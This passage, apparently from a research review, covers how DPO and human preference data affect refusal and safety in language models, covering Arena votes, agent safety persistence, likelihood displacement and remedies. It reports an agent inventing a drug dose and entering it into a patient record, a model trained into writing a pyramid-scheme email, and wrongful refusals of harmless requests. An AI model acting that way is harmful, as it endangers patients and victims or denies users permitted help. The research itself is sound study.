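Movva and colleagues found that refusing lowered a response's win rate in the Arena data by 31 points, more than any other feature. They relabelled the harmful examples and trained reward models on the corrected data. The safety score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by 37% without reducing general performance. They didn't train a chat model with DPO on the corrected pairs, but DPO fits comparisons with the same kind of loss function as a reward model, so the result strengthens the case that the votes themselves make models less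 safe.

Feedback in logs of ordinary conversations has the same problem as Arena's labels. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that users tend to praise a model for not refusing improper requests. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in those logs, so they would affect fewer pairs.

Inferring preferences from users' behaviour instead of their praise wouldn't necessarily help. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared conversations in which a model refused a prompt with conversations in which the same model answered a nearly identical one. For about half of the models that could be measured precisely, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. A company that treated continued use as a sign of preference would therefore be training its model against refusing.

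*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that when people disagree about whether a model should comply or refuse, AI judges tend to favour the response that complies, so they are not a reliable fix either.

The wording of a refusal affects how people react to it, however. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people judge 3,840 request-response pairs. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. So raters are partly punishing curtness, and a dataset whose refusals are all curt will exaggerate how much people object to a model holding back.

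### Expert raters and clinical safety

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts vote for the safer answer. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blinded comparisons between answers from 13 language models. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other criteria, so the researchers could check each vote against the voter's own ratings.

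Among the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the clinicians rated the answer they chose no higher on harmlessness than the one they rejected in 46.0% of votes, and lower in only 4.0%. Most of these were therefore ties on harmlessness, where the clinicians chose for some other reason. A tied pair can't teach a model which answer is less harmful, though a tie isn't necessarily a failure, since both answers may have been safe.

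The researchers then measured how well different features predicted the votes, using a pseudo-R² on which 0 means no better than chance. Length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588 and the ratings of accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, so presentation predicted the votes slightly better. Whether an answer refused or referred the patient onwards had almost no predictive value (0.0002).

These preferences work against safety much less than Arena's do. They resemble the data in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), where refusal barely distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones. The clinical study evaluated models without training any, and most of its questions were ones a model should answer. But it does show that expertise alone doesn't make people judge safety when they are asked which answer is better.

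### Agents that kept most of their safety training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that helpfulness training did not reliably erode safety, contrary to what Plaut expected and what the Arena results might suggest. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model acts as an agent, using tools over several steps while a second model simulates the results. One task asks the agent to give a patient a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without specifying the dose. Qwen 2.5 7B made up a number and entered it in the patient's record, but after safety training it asked for the dose.

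Plaut started from four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Their developers had given them safety training, but the models scored poorly on ToolEmu because they typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. They had little safe behaviour for helpfulness training to reduce, so Plaut first trained them on safety with DPO, and then on helpfulness.

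Plaut built the pairs by having 27 models attempt every task. Another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Each pair consisted of two attempts at the same task whose scores on the relevant measure differed by at least 2. Half the tasks were for training and half for testing. A different evaluator scored the tests, so a model couldn't do well just by learning the first evaluator's quirks.

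Write $S$ for a model's average safety score on the test tasks. The persistence of safety is

$$\frac{S(\text{safety, then helpfulness})-S(\text{helpfulness only})}{S(\text{safety only})-S(\text{helpfulness only})}.$$

Persistence is the fraction of the gap between the safety-only model and the helpfulness-only model that remains after the second stage of training. For example, if the helpfulness-only model scored 1.0, the safety-only model 2.5 and the model with both stages 2.26, persistence would be 1.26 divided by 1.5, or 84%.

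When helpfulness training followed safety training, models kept an average of 84% of their safety gains, with β at either 0.05 or 0.1. Individual results ranged from 64% for NeMo to 105% for Qwen, where the excess over 100% is probably noise. When safety training came second, only 11% of the helpfulness gains persisted with β at 0.05, and 4% with β at 0.1.

Plaut compared every trained model with the model it came from and found that gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness, and vice versa, along a fairly straight line (R² = 0.77). Training on both at once did not avoid this tradeoff, as the result fell on the same line.

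GPT-5.1 scored well on both measures, so the tasks don't force this trade-off. Its attempts were also among the training data. A shortage of pairs may explain the trade-off, since the combined runs had about 2,100 or 3,600 pairs, depending on the evaluator, while the others had over 10,000.

Plaut presents the work as "a new axis of analysis" rather than a contradiction of the chat studies, which seems right. The chat studies measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Most ToolEmu requests are legitimate, and the danger lies in how the agent carries them out. If the task is to send firefighters to a burning building, refusing could be one of the least safe things to do. An agent that checks a patient's records before changing a dose is both careful and useful, so safety training and helpfulness training may overlap here, whereas a model can't both refuse a request and comply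 with it. Plaut suggests this overlap as a possible reason that safety training persists, but didn't test it.

Another possible explanation is that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much. Plaut is sceptical of this but hasn't ruled it out. The experiments also cover only one benchmark and four fairly small models.

### What might reconcile these results

The cases seem to differ in whether the model already behaved safely before the helpfulness comparisons began, and in whether those comparisons rewarded, penalised or ignored safe behaviour.

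| Case | Safe behaviour beforehand? | Effect of the pairs on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 on UltraFeedback | Yes | Mostly ignore it | Little change |
| Tülu 2 on HH-RLHF | Yes | Reward it | Slight gain |
| Tülu 2 on Chatbot Arena | Yes | Punish it | Large loss |
| ToolEmu agents, safety training first | Yes, from Plaut's training | Mostly ignore it | 84% of the gain kept |

Plaut's data fit this reading. Across the attempts used to build the pairs, helpfulness and safety scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), so preferring the more helpful attempt did not, on the whole, mean preferring the less safe one. Zephyr also fits, since it apparently had few refusals to lose when DPO began.

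This explanation is an inference that none of these studies tests directly. Ivison and colleagues kept the starting model fixed, but their datasets differ in prompts, size and writing style as well as in how often a refusal is the preferred response. The agents differ from Tülu in nearly every respect. The explanation also does not fully explain why the agents lost some safety even though their helpfulness pairs mostly did not address it. That loss could be a side effect of shared weights.

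A direct test would need only three training runs of the same model: one on the Arena pairs as they are, one without the pairs that set a refusal against a compliant answer, and one with the labels corrected on whichever of those pairs concern real harm. If the explanation is right, most of the damage should disappear in the second run, and the third should match or beat the SFT model. The researchers would need to report refusals of safe and unsafe prompts separately, because a model that simply refused more of everything could otherwise look safer.

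The explanation also implies that combining datasets can cancel out their effects on refusal. Movva and colleagues point out that developers often combine preference datasets, and that raters in HH-RLHF favour turning down unethical requests while Arena's voters vote against refusals. In the simplified case above, only the overall share $p$ matters. If refusals won 80% of 1,000 pairs about refusing in one dataset and 20% of 1,000 in the other, the combined 2,000 pairs would give a $p$ of one half and a margin of zero, so they would have no overall push towards refusing.

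## When the chosen and rejected answers are too alike

DPO can make a model comply with harmful requests more often if most of the rejected responses in its training pairs are refusals. This can happen even when every prompt is harmful and every chosen response is a refusal, as in data a developer might collect to make a model safer.

The cause is likelihood displacement, in which the chosen responses lose probability while the DPO loss improves. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls displacement benign if the responses that become more probable instead are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

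In ordinary chat, displacement often seems harmless because most questions have many good answers. Zephyr's chosen responses became much less probable during DPO, yet its benchmark scores rose. In mathematics, few answers are correct, so almost any displacement does harm. Refusals are more like chat, since there are many ways to decline a request, so one might expect probability to move harmlessly from one refusal to another.

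### One word against another

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues gave a model prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model would say it, with single-token answers. After a short round of SFT, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts for each pair of tokens. Earlier work had attributed displacement to conflicts between training examples, long responses or models that were too small, but none of these can explain it in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers.

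| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other spellings of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
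| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |

When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the chosen word, such as a lower-case "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words that mean the opposite of the chosen one.

To pick a token, a model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and takes the dot product of that list with each token's own list. A higher product makes the token more probable. A DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list, which also raises the dot product for every other token whose list points in that direction.

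Suppose each list contains just one number, which is 2 for "No", 3 for the more emphatic "Never" and −2 for "Yes". The difference between the chosen answer, "No", and the rejected answer, "Never", is 2 − 3 = −1, so an update might lower the hidden embedding by 1. The score of "No" then falls by 2, the score of "Never" falls by 3, and the score of "Yes" rises by 2. If their probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 before the update, they are about 0.13, 0.003 and 0.86 after it. The loss has improved because "No" is now 46 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times, but the model will usually answer "Yes".

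Subtracting one near-synonym's vector from another's removes most of what they share, and what remains may have little to do with the chosen word. In Gemma 2B, with "No" chosen and "Never" rejected, the difference had a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and a component of length 3.14 at right angles to it.

The toy example leaves out that training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which has the opposite effect of pushing the chosen token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stayed fixed and only those lists changed, the chosen token's probability would never fall.

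The shift towards opposite meanings was also short-lived. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average after five steps, but by step 25 the probability of a lower-case "no" had risen by 90. By then, words of opposite meaning were no longer among those whose probability had risen most in any of the three models.

### A score for similarity

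For full responses, one can start from the formula for side effects given earlier and apply it to the chosen response itself. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. One small step on the pair changes the chosen response's log probability by approximately

$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big).$$

The term $\|g_w\|^2$ measures how much training on the chosen response raises its probability. The term $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how much pushing down the rejected response also lowers the probability of the chosen one, because the two responses rely on some of the same weights. If the second term is larger than the first, the chosen response becomes less probable.

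Computing a full gradient for every response would be expensive. Razin and colleagues derive a cheaper measure by treating the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust them directly. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

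$$\mathrm{CHES}=S_w\cdot S_l-\|S_w\|^2.$$

This is drag minus lift, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the chosen response has $S_w=(2,1)$, so that $\|S_w\|^2=5$. If the rejected response has $S_l=(3,1)$, the dot product is 7 and the score is $7-5=2$. If it has $S_l=(0,2)$, the dot product is 2 and the score is $2-5=-3$. The theory predicts more displacement from the pair that scores 2. The score leaves out some terms of the full theory and sets the coefficients of the rest to one, so zero isn't an exact dividing line.

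Length also affects the score. In Llama 3 8B, over 99% of the dot products between embeddings of different responses in UltraFeedback were positive, so a longer rejected response usually raises the score. The pairs with the highest scores often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. A length-normalised version replaces the sums with averages. Suppose that in the example the chosen response has two tokens, the rejected response with the sum (3,1) has three, and the one with the sum (0,2) has two. The score for (3,1) then drops from 2 to about −0.08, and the score for (0,2) rises from −3 to −0.75, so their order is the same but the gap between them is much smaller.

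To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback, selected five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained each model on each group separately. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so responses can be too alike for DPO without sharing much wording.

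The score measures each pair in isolation, but training on other pairs can also lower the probability of a chosen response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that updates from one pair affect responses with related meanings in other pairs, and suggests this is another cause of displacement.

### Refusal pairs that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more often. Training used about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, so the pairs were on-policy. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and if both answers had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

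Both models already refused most of these requests, and in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. One pass of DPO, with β at 0.1, cut Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. One prompt asked for an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original answers were both refusals, but after it was trained to prefer one over the other, it wrote the email.

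Refusing was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop in refusals. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the drop was not due to how the reward model ranked refusals either. Some pairs consisted of two compliant answers, which train the model directly towards compliance, but refusal rates still dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals.

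The safer a model already is, the more of its on-policy pairs will be two refusals. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests with probability 0.9, independently for each response. Then 81% of its pairs will be two refusals, and only 18% will contain one refusal and one compliant answer. At 0.99, the figures are 98% and 2%. If a developer repeats this procedure in rounds on a fairly safe model, each round that makes the model safer will leave fewer useful pairs for the next.

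The results of this experiment may not generalise far, because it used only two small models from 2024 and a few hundred prompts. The researchers also picked the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell, and a lower one might have done less damage. They don't claim the effect is universal, and they point out that many developers have used DPO successfully. Their theory describes how probabilities change at a single moment, not over a whole training run.

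### What prevented the drop

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. One was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which is about 18 pairs. Another was to add an SFT term to the loss, which rewards the model for making the chosen response more probable in absolute terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The remaining approach was to replace the models' own answers with SORRY-Bench's human-labelled responses, which came from a variety of models. These pairs always contained one refusal and one compliant answer.

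| Training | Change in chosen log probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled responses | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose, by more than with the SFT term |

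Filtering did better than the SFT term, even though the researchers had tried three values of λ and kept the one that gave the highest refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

The table shows that with the filtered pairs, the log probability of Gemma's chosen refusals fell almost as much as in the run that went wrong, yet the model refused more often. A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is therefore not enough to make a model unsafe. A developer who tracked only that number would have mistaken the best of these runs for a failure.

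The outcome seems to depend on which responses the training pushes down. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. Training on low-scoring pairs would therefore have mostly pushed down harmful compliance, and the probability lost by the chosen refusals presumably went to other refusals.

The CHES score may not be needed for this purpose, because the judge model had already labelled every answer. A developer could use those labels to discard the pairs in which both answers are safe or both are unsafe. A good test would compare the lowest-scoring pairs with an equally large random sample of pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies. If the two sets did equally well, the labels would be enough. The score might still be useful where nobody has labelled the individual answers. Razin and colleagues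 say that its wider usefulness needs more investigation.

It's harder to say why the human-labelled responses worked, because any of three differences could explain it. The responses were more varied, every pair had one refusal and one compliant answer, and the learning rate was a fifth of that in the other runs.

### Pairs that add nothing to SFT

Similar pairs may also fail more mildly, by teaching the model very little. In *Safer-Instruct*, Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023) trained Alpaca, an early 7-billion-parameter chat model, on two datasets. One was a sample of HH-RLHF. For the other, they took harmful text from sources such as hate speech collections and Reddit, and had a model write instructions that the text could answer. The harmful text became the rejected response, and GPT-4 wrote the chosen one. In both cases they mixed equal amounts of safety and helpfulness data and ran SFT before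 DPO.

They then had GPT-4 judge what share of the model's answers to 900 test prompts were safe.

| Training data | Safe answers after SFT | Safe answers after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.9% | 71.8% |
| Safer-Instruct | 68.8% | 85.9% |

The original Alpaca scored 39.6%, so SFT produced most of the improvement with either dataset. DPO on HH-RLHF then added 0.9 points, or about eight answers out of 900, which could easily be chance. DPO on the new dataset added 17.1 points. A third of the test prompts came from the same source as the new training data, which favours that dataset, but DPO also added about 15 points on each of the two outside sets of prompts.

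Shi and colleagues speculate that the same model probably wrote both responses in each HH-RLHF pair, making them too similar to provide a strong signal. Their own pairs contrast GPT-4 responses with human-written abuse. The explanation is plausible, and Meta reports that dissimilar pairs worked well in Llama 3's safety training. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, labels and helpfulness data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how similar the responses were. DPO on HH-RLHF also slightly raised Tülu 2's safety score in experiments by Ivison and colleagues, so the dataset can still be useful for DPO.

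### Changing the loss instead of the pairs

Other researchers have tried to prevent displacement by changing the loss. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. They show that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that penalises change only on the responses in the data. Let $t$ be a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL penalty for that response is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37, rather than at $t=1$, where the probability is unchanged. If some response outside the data would earn at least as high a reward as those in it, which is likely when the data has only two per prompt, the best solutions to this objective reduce the probability of every response in the data,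 including the chosen ones, to about 37% of its reference value or less.

Pipano and colleagues replace $t\log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, works like DPO with a β that varies with each response's probability. If a chosen response falls to half its original probability, its β doubles, which should counteract the decline.

They tested this by training Llama 3 8B Instruct on summaries of forum posts. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, only 4.21% did. After four passes, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the starting model's 34.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for SquaredPO. After one pass, the two methods did not clearly differ. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO.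 The tests covered summaries and general chat, so they don't show whether SquaredPO would have preserved refusals.

More generally, new losses may not help much. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which studies DPO with an added SFT term, cites a comparison of 20 DPO variants in which none beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

Another approach keeps the close pairs but uses them differently. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that such pairs can contain useful information even when they are unsuitable for direct training with a DPO-style loss. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument and present a method called MixDPO. They sort UltraFeedback's pairs by the difference between the two responses' ratings, run DPO on the pairs with larger differences, and then run SFT on the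 chosen responses from the 7,387 closest pairs. SFT raises the probability of the chosen response directly, so it avoids displacement on those pairs.

With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 9.4% to 14.4%. The gain was sensitive to the cutoff, and the win rate dropped to 3.8% when about half of the pairs went to SFT. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, MixDPO scored 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4%.

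Pang and colleagues didn't test their method on safety, where two responses with similar ratings may both be harmful. SFT on the chosen one would then teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

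## When training scores improve but behaviour does not

DPO training software usually reports the average margin and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a margin above zero. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) uses both scores and gives half credit for a margin of zero, so an untrained model starts with an accuracy of 0.5. A model can do very well on both scores and still carry out harmful requests.

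One reason is that both scores measure change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a refusal a log probability of −40 and a harmful answer −10, and training moves them to −35 and −15. With β at 0.1, the margin is 1.0 and the pair counts as correct, but the harmful answer is still about 485 million times as probable as the refusal. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) therefore distinguishes the accuracy reported in training from ranking accuracy, which depends on whether the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

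Ranking accuracy is also not enough, because the model may never write either of the two texts. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that only some form of win rate accounts for both people's preferences and how often the model gives each answer. A win rate compares answers the model has written with a competitor's answers. For safety, the nearest equivalent is to give the model harmful requests and count how often it refuses.

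### A margin of 1.03 and no refusals

The second of three attempts to make the Brazilian Portuguese model Manacá refuse harmful requests shows how far training scores can diverge from behaviour. The researchers built on-policy pairs and set β to 0.1. In each pair, the chosen response was a good refusal and the rejected one was the model's own harmful answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports figures for two runs.

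| Run | Steps | Margin | Training accuracy | Refusals of new harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, two passes | 24 | 0.006 | 0.56 | No effect |
| Higher learning rate, three passes | 153 | 1.03 | About 1 | 0 of 16 |

After the second run, the researchers tried four prompts from the model's training data, and it refused none of them. DPO had trained a small set of added weights, and the researchers tested the model without merging them into the original weights, so rounding during a merge can't have erased the change.

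The paper reports an average reward of 0.85 for the chosen responses, and dividing by β gives a rise of 8.5 in their log probability. Training had therefore made a typical chosen refusal about 4,900 times more probable, while a typical harmful answer had dropped to about a sixth of its earlier probability.

To see how the model could still comply every time, write the log probability of a response as a sum over its tokens:

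$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

The log probability of a stored response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the stored tokens before it. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens. The first starts with a probability of 0.001, and each of the others has a probability of 0.6 given the tokens before it. If training raises the first to 0.002 and the others to 0.9, the whole refusal becomes about 4,400 times more probable. But the model will still open with that first token only about twice in 1,000 attempts, and if it always picks the most probable token, it never will.

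The Manacá researchers give a similar explanation for their result: the margin is measured on two given texts, whereas the first token the model picks determines whether it refuses. This is plausible, but unconfirmed because they don't report first-token probabilities.

The same gap appears outside DPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, distinguishes accuracy at continuing a correct answer from accuracy at producing one unaided. In one example, a counting task, reinforcement learning on the model's own graded answers raised unaided accuracy from about 78% to 100% in around 127 steps. This works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, and a model that never refuses produces no refusals to reward.

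Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, attribute part of the problem to how little a response's first tokens contribute to its score. These tokens are the hardest to predict and influence everything after them, but DPO weights all tokens equally and the later ones far outnumber them. Their remedy is to cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. This raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7% with a model based on Mistral 7B, and from 65.9% to 70.4% with Llama 3 8B Instruct, but the Llama model's score on Arena-Hard fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. Xiao and colleagues did not test safety. The method might suit refusals, which are often much shorter than the harmful answers they are paired with, because the cut would concentrate training on how the harmful answer begins.

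Manacá's other two attempts, the first and third, used off-policy pairs. The first took them from the harmful part of a Portuguese dataset, and the model over-optimised instead of improving. The third used a newer version of the model, about 28,400 ready-made pairs and a second dataset, but also did not make the model safe.

These attempts are weak evidence about DPO in general. The model has only 1.7 billion parameters, and the better-documented runs were short. Zero refusals in 16 tests is compatible with a true refusal rate of nearly 20%. At a margin of 1.03, a pair still has a weight of 0.26, about half its starting value, so more steps or a higher learning rate might have changed the model's behaviour. Razin and colleagues changed refusal rates drastically with a single pass over about 370 prompts, though the rates fell instead of rising.

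The newer model, which had refused about 1–3% of harmful requests, refused 97.2% of 218 new ones after SFT on refusals. It also wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. The training data contained 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers to harmless requests and with general instructions. SFT directly raises the probability of the refusal, including its first token, and widening the gap between the refusal and another response doesn't by itself reduce the SFT loss. This isn't a controlled comparison with DPO, because the training data differed and the detailed DPO figures come from the older model.

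### Pairs written by other models

Manacá's second attempt shows that on-policy pairs don't guarantee a change in behaviour. Off-policy pairs tend to make the problem worse, since the margin is then computed on texts the model would hardly ever write.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained 770-million-parameter models with a close relative of DPO. Some models learned from a fixed set of stored pairs, and others from fresh answers they wrote during training. The models trained on fixed pairs put 60–70% of the stored pairs in the right order, while those trained on fresh answers stayed below 50%. Yet the models trained on fresh answers wrote better answers on all four tasks, including one on harmlessness. Among the models trained on fixed pairs, accuracy at ordering pairs correlated little with answer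 quality.

To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved every answer from the runs with fresh data, shuffled them and used them as a fixed dataset. This mostly failed to close the gap. Pairs written by a much better model did not close it either, but pairs resembling what the starting model would write helped. The experiments used small models, and the larger ones among them showed the same gap.

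*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a mechanism in which lowering the probability of an already very unlikely response shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely, which can make the model repeat itself. The effect is weaker with on-policy pairs because the rejected response starts out more likely. If a model habitually complies with harmful requests, compliance is already likely, so training against another model's harmful answer might make the first model's own harmful answers more likely.

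In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how the source of the preference pairs affects safety. They gave six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters the same SFT, half of it on safety data, then ran DPO on pairs built in seven ways from the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers to 100 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The attack success rates below are averages over the six models.

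| Chosen and rejected responses | Who judged them | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer over the model's own | Nobody compared the two | 56.5% |
| Larger model's answer over the model's own | Nobody compared the two | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | Nobody compared the two | 53.8% |
| Best over worst from six similar models | Reward model | 28.3% |
| SafeRLHF's original pairs | People | 25.7% |
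| Best over worst from all 11 models | Reward model | 22.2% |
| Best over worst of the model's own answers | Reward model | 14.3% |

When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When both the chosen and rejected responses came from the model itself, the loss stayed relatively high and fell slowly, but the finished models were much safer. A simple linear classifier could distinguish GPT-4o's answers from the models' own almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO had taught the models to recognise superficial differences instead of safe behaviour.

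They could not identify which differences mattered. For one set of pairs, the attack success rate was 51%. Matching response lengths changed it to 49%, removing formatting quirks to 60%, and matching relevance to the prompt to 53%.

How the responses were labelled may explain more of the difference in the table than where they came from. In the three worst methods, the model's own answer was always labelled as the rejected one, whether or not it was harmful. These models had already gone through safety training, so some of the rejected answers were probably refusals, and DPO would have made those less likely. The four methods in which people or a reward model judged both responses all did far better, even when other models had written the responses. Among those four, the model's own answers still did best.

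The size of the advantage also depends on the measure. On a second, keyword-based attack success rate that Wang and colleagues report, the Llama 2 model trained on its own answers scored 66%, slightly worse than the 64% for the model trained with GPT-4o's answers.

### SafeRLHF from several starting points

In their experiments on SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues varied the starting model, the selection of pairs and the source of the answers. They began with Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released alongside the dataset, and higher scores are better.

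| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, second round | 99.7% | −3.27 |
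| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor first result to the mismatch between the Alpaca model's answers and those in the comparison pairs. Further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers reduced the mismatch and raised the safety rate after DPO by 16.4 points. Some of that gain may come directly from the SFT. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a safety rate of 52.1% for a Llama 2 SFT model. If this is the model that received the further SFT, its safety rate was already 10.5 points higher than the Alpaca model's before DPO.

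Removing pairs of two unsafe answers, in which the preferred answer was always harmful, improved both safety and helpfulness. Removing pairs of two safe answers raised the safety rate by another 15 points but lowered helpfulness by more than 5. The pairs of safe answers were the only ones that Xu and colleagues had labelled by helpfulness instead of safety.

For iterative DPO, the model given further SFT generated new answers, and a learned reward model selected the preferred ones. After each round, the latest model became the reference for the next. One round gave a safety rate of 86.7%, compared with 71.8% for DPO on the stored pairs from the same starting model. The labels changed along with the answers, so the on-policy data may not account for all of the improvement.

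Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety by the second round but remained much less helpful. The starting model made little difference to PPO, which reached 99.6% with the further SFT and 99.5% without it.

On-policy pairs worked here, which seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' experiment, where such pairs made two chat models refuse less. Most pairs in that experiment compared two refusals, whereas Xu and colleagues' model wrote many unsafe answers at first, which would have produced more pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because the later rounds started from models that were already more than 99% safe and did no visible damage.

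### Does DPO neglect the refusal?

Two groups of researchers trace part of the problem to the DPO loss. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO suppresses harmful answers more than it strengthens refusals. The weight on a pair shrinks as the margin between the two responses grows, whichever response's probability has changed. Suppose β is 0.5 and the harmful answer's log probability falls by 10 while the refusal's stays the same. The margin is then 5 and the weight is below 0.01, so the pair has little further effect on the model, although the refusal is no more likely than before. The refusal can also become less likely during training, which is called likelihood displacement.

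Their alternative, dual-objective optimisation for refusal (DOOR), trains the two responses separately. Write $y_s$ for the safe response, $y_h$ for the harmful one, $y_h^{<k}$ for a short opening of the harmful one, and $\Delta$ for the change in log probability since training began. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=-\log\pi_\theta\big(y_s\mid x,\,y_h^{<k}\big)-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(y_h)\big).$$

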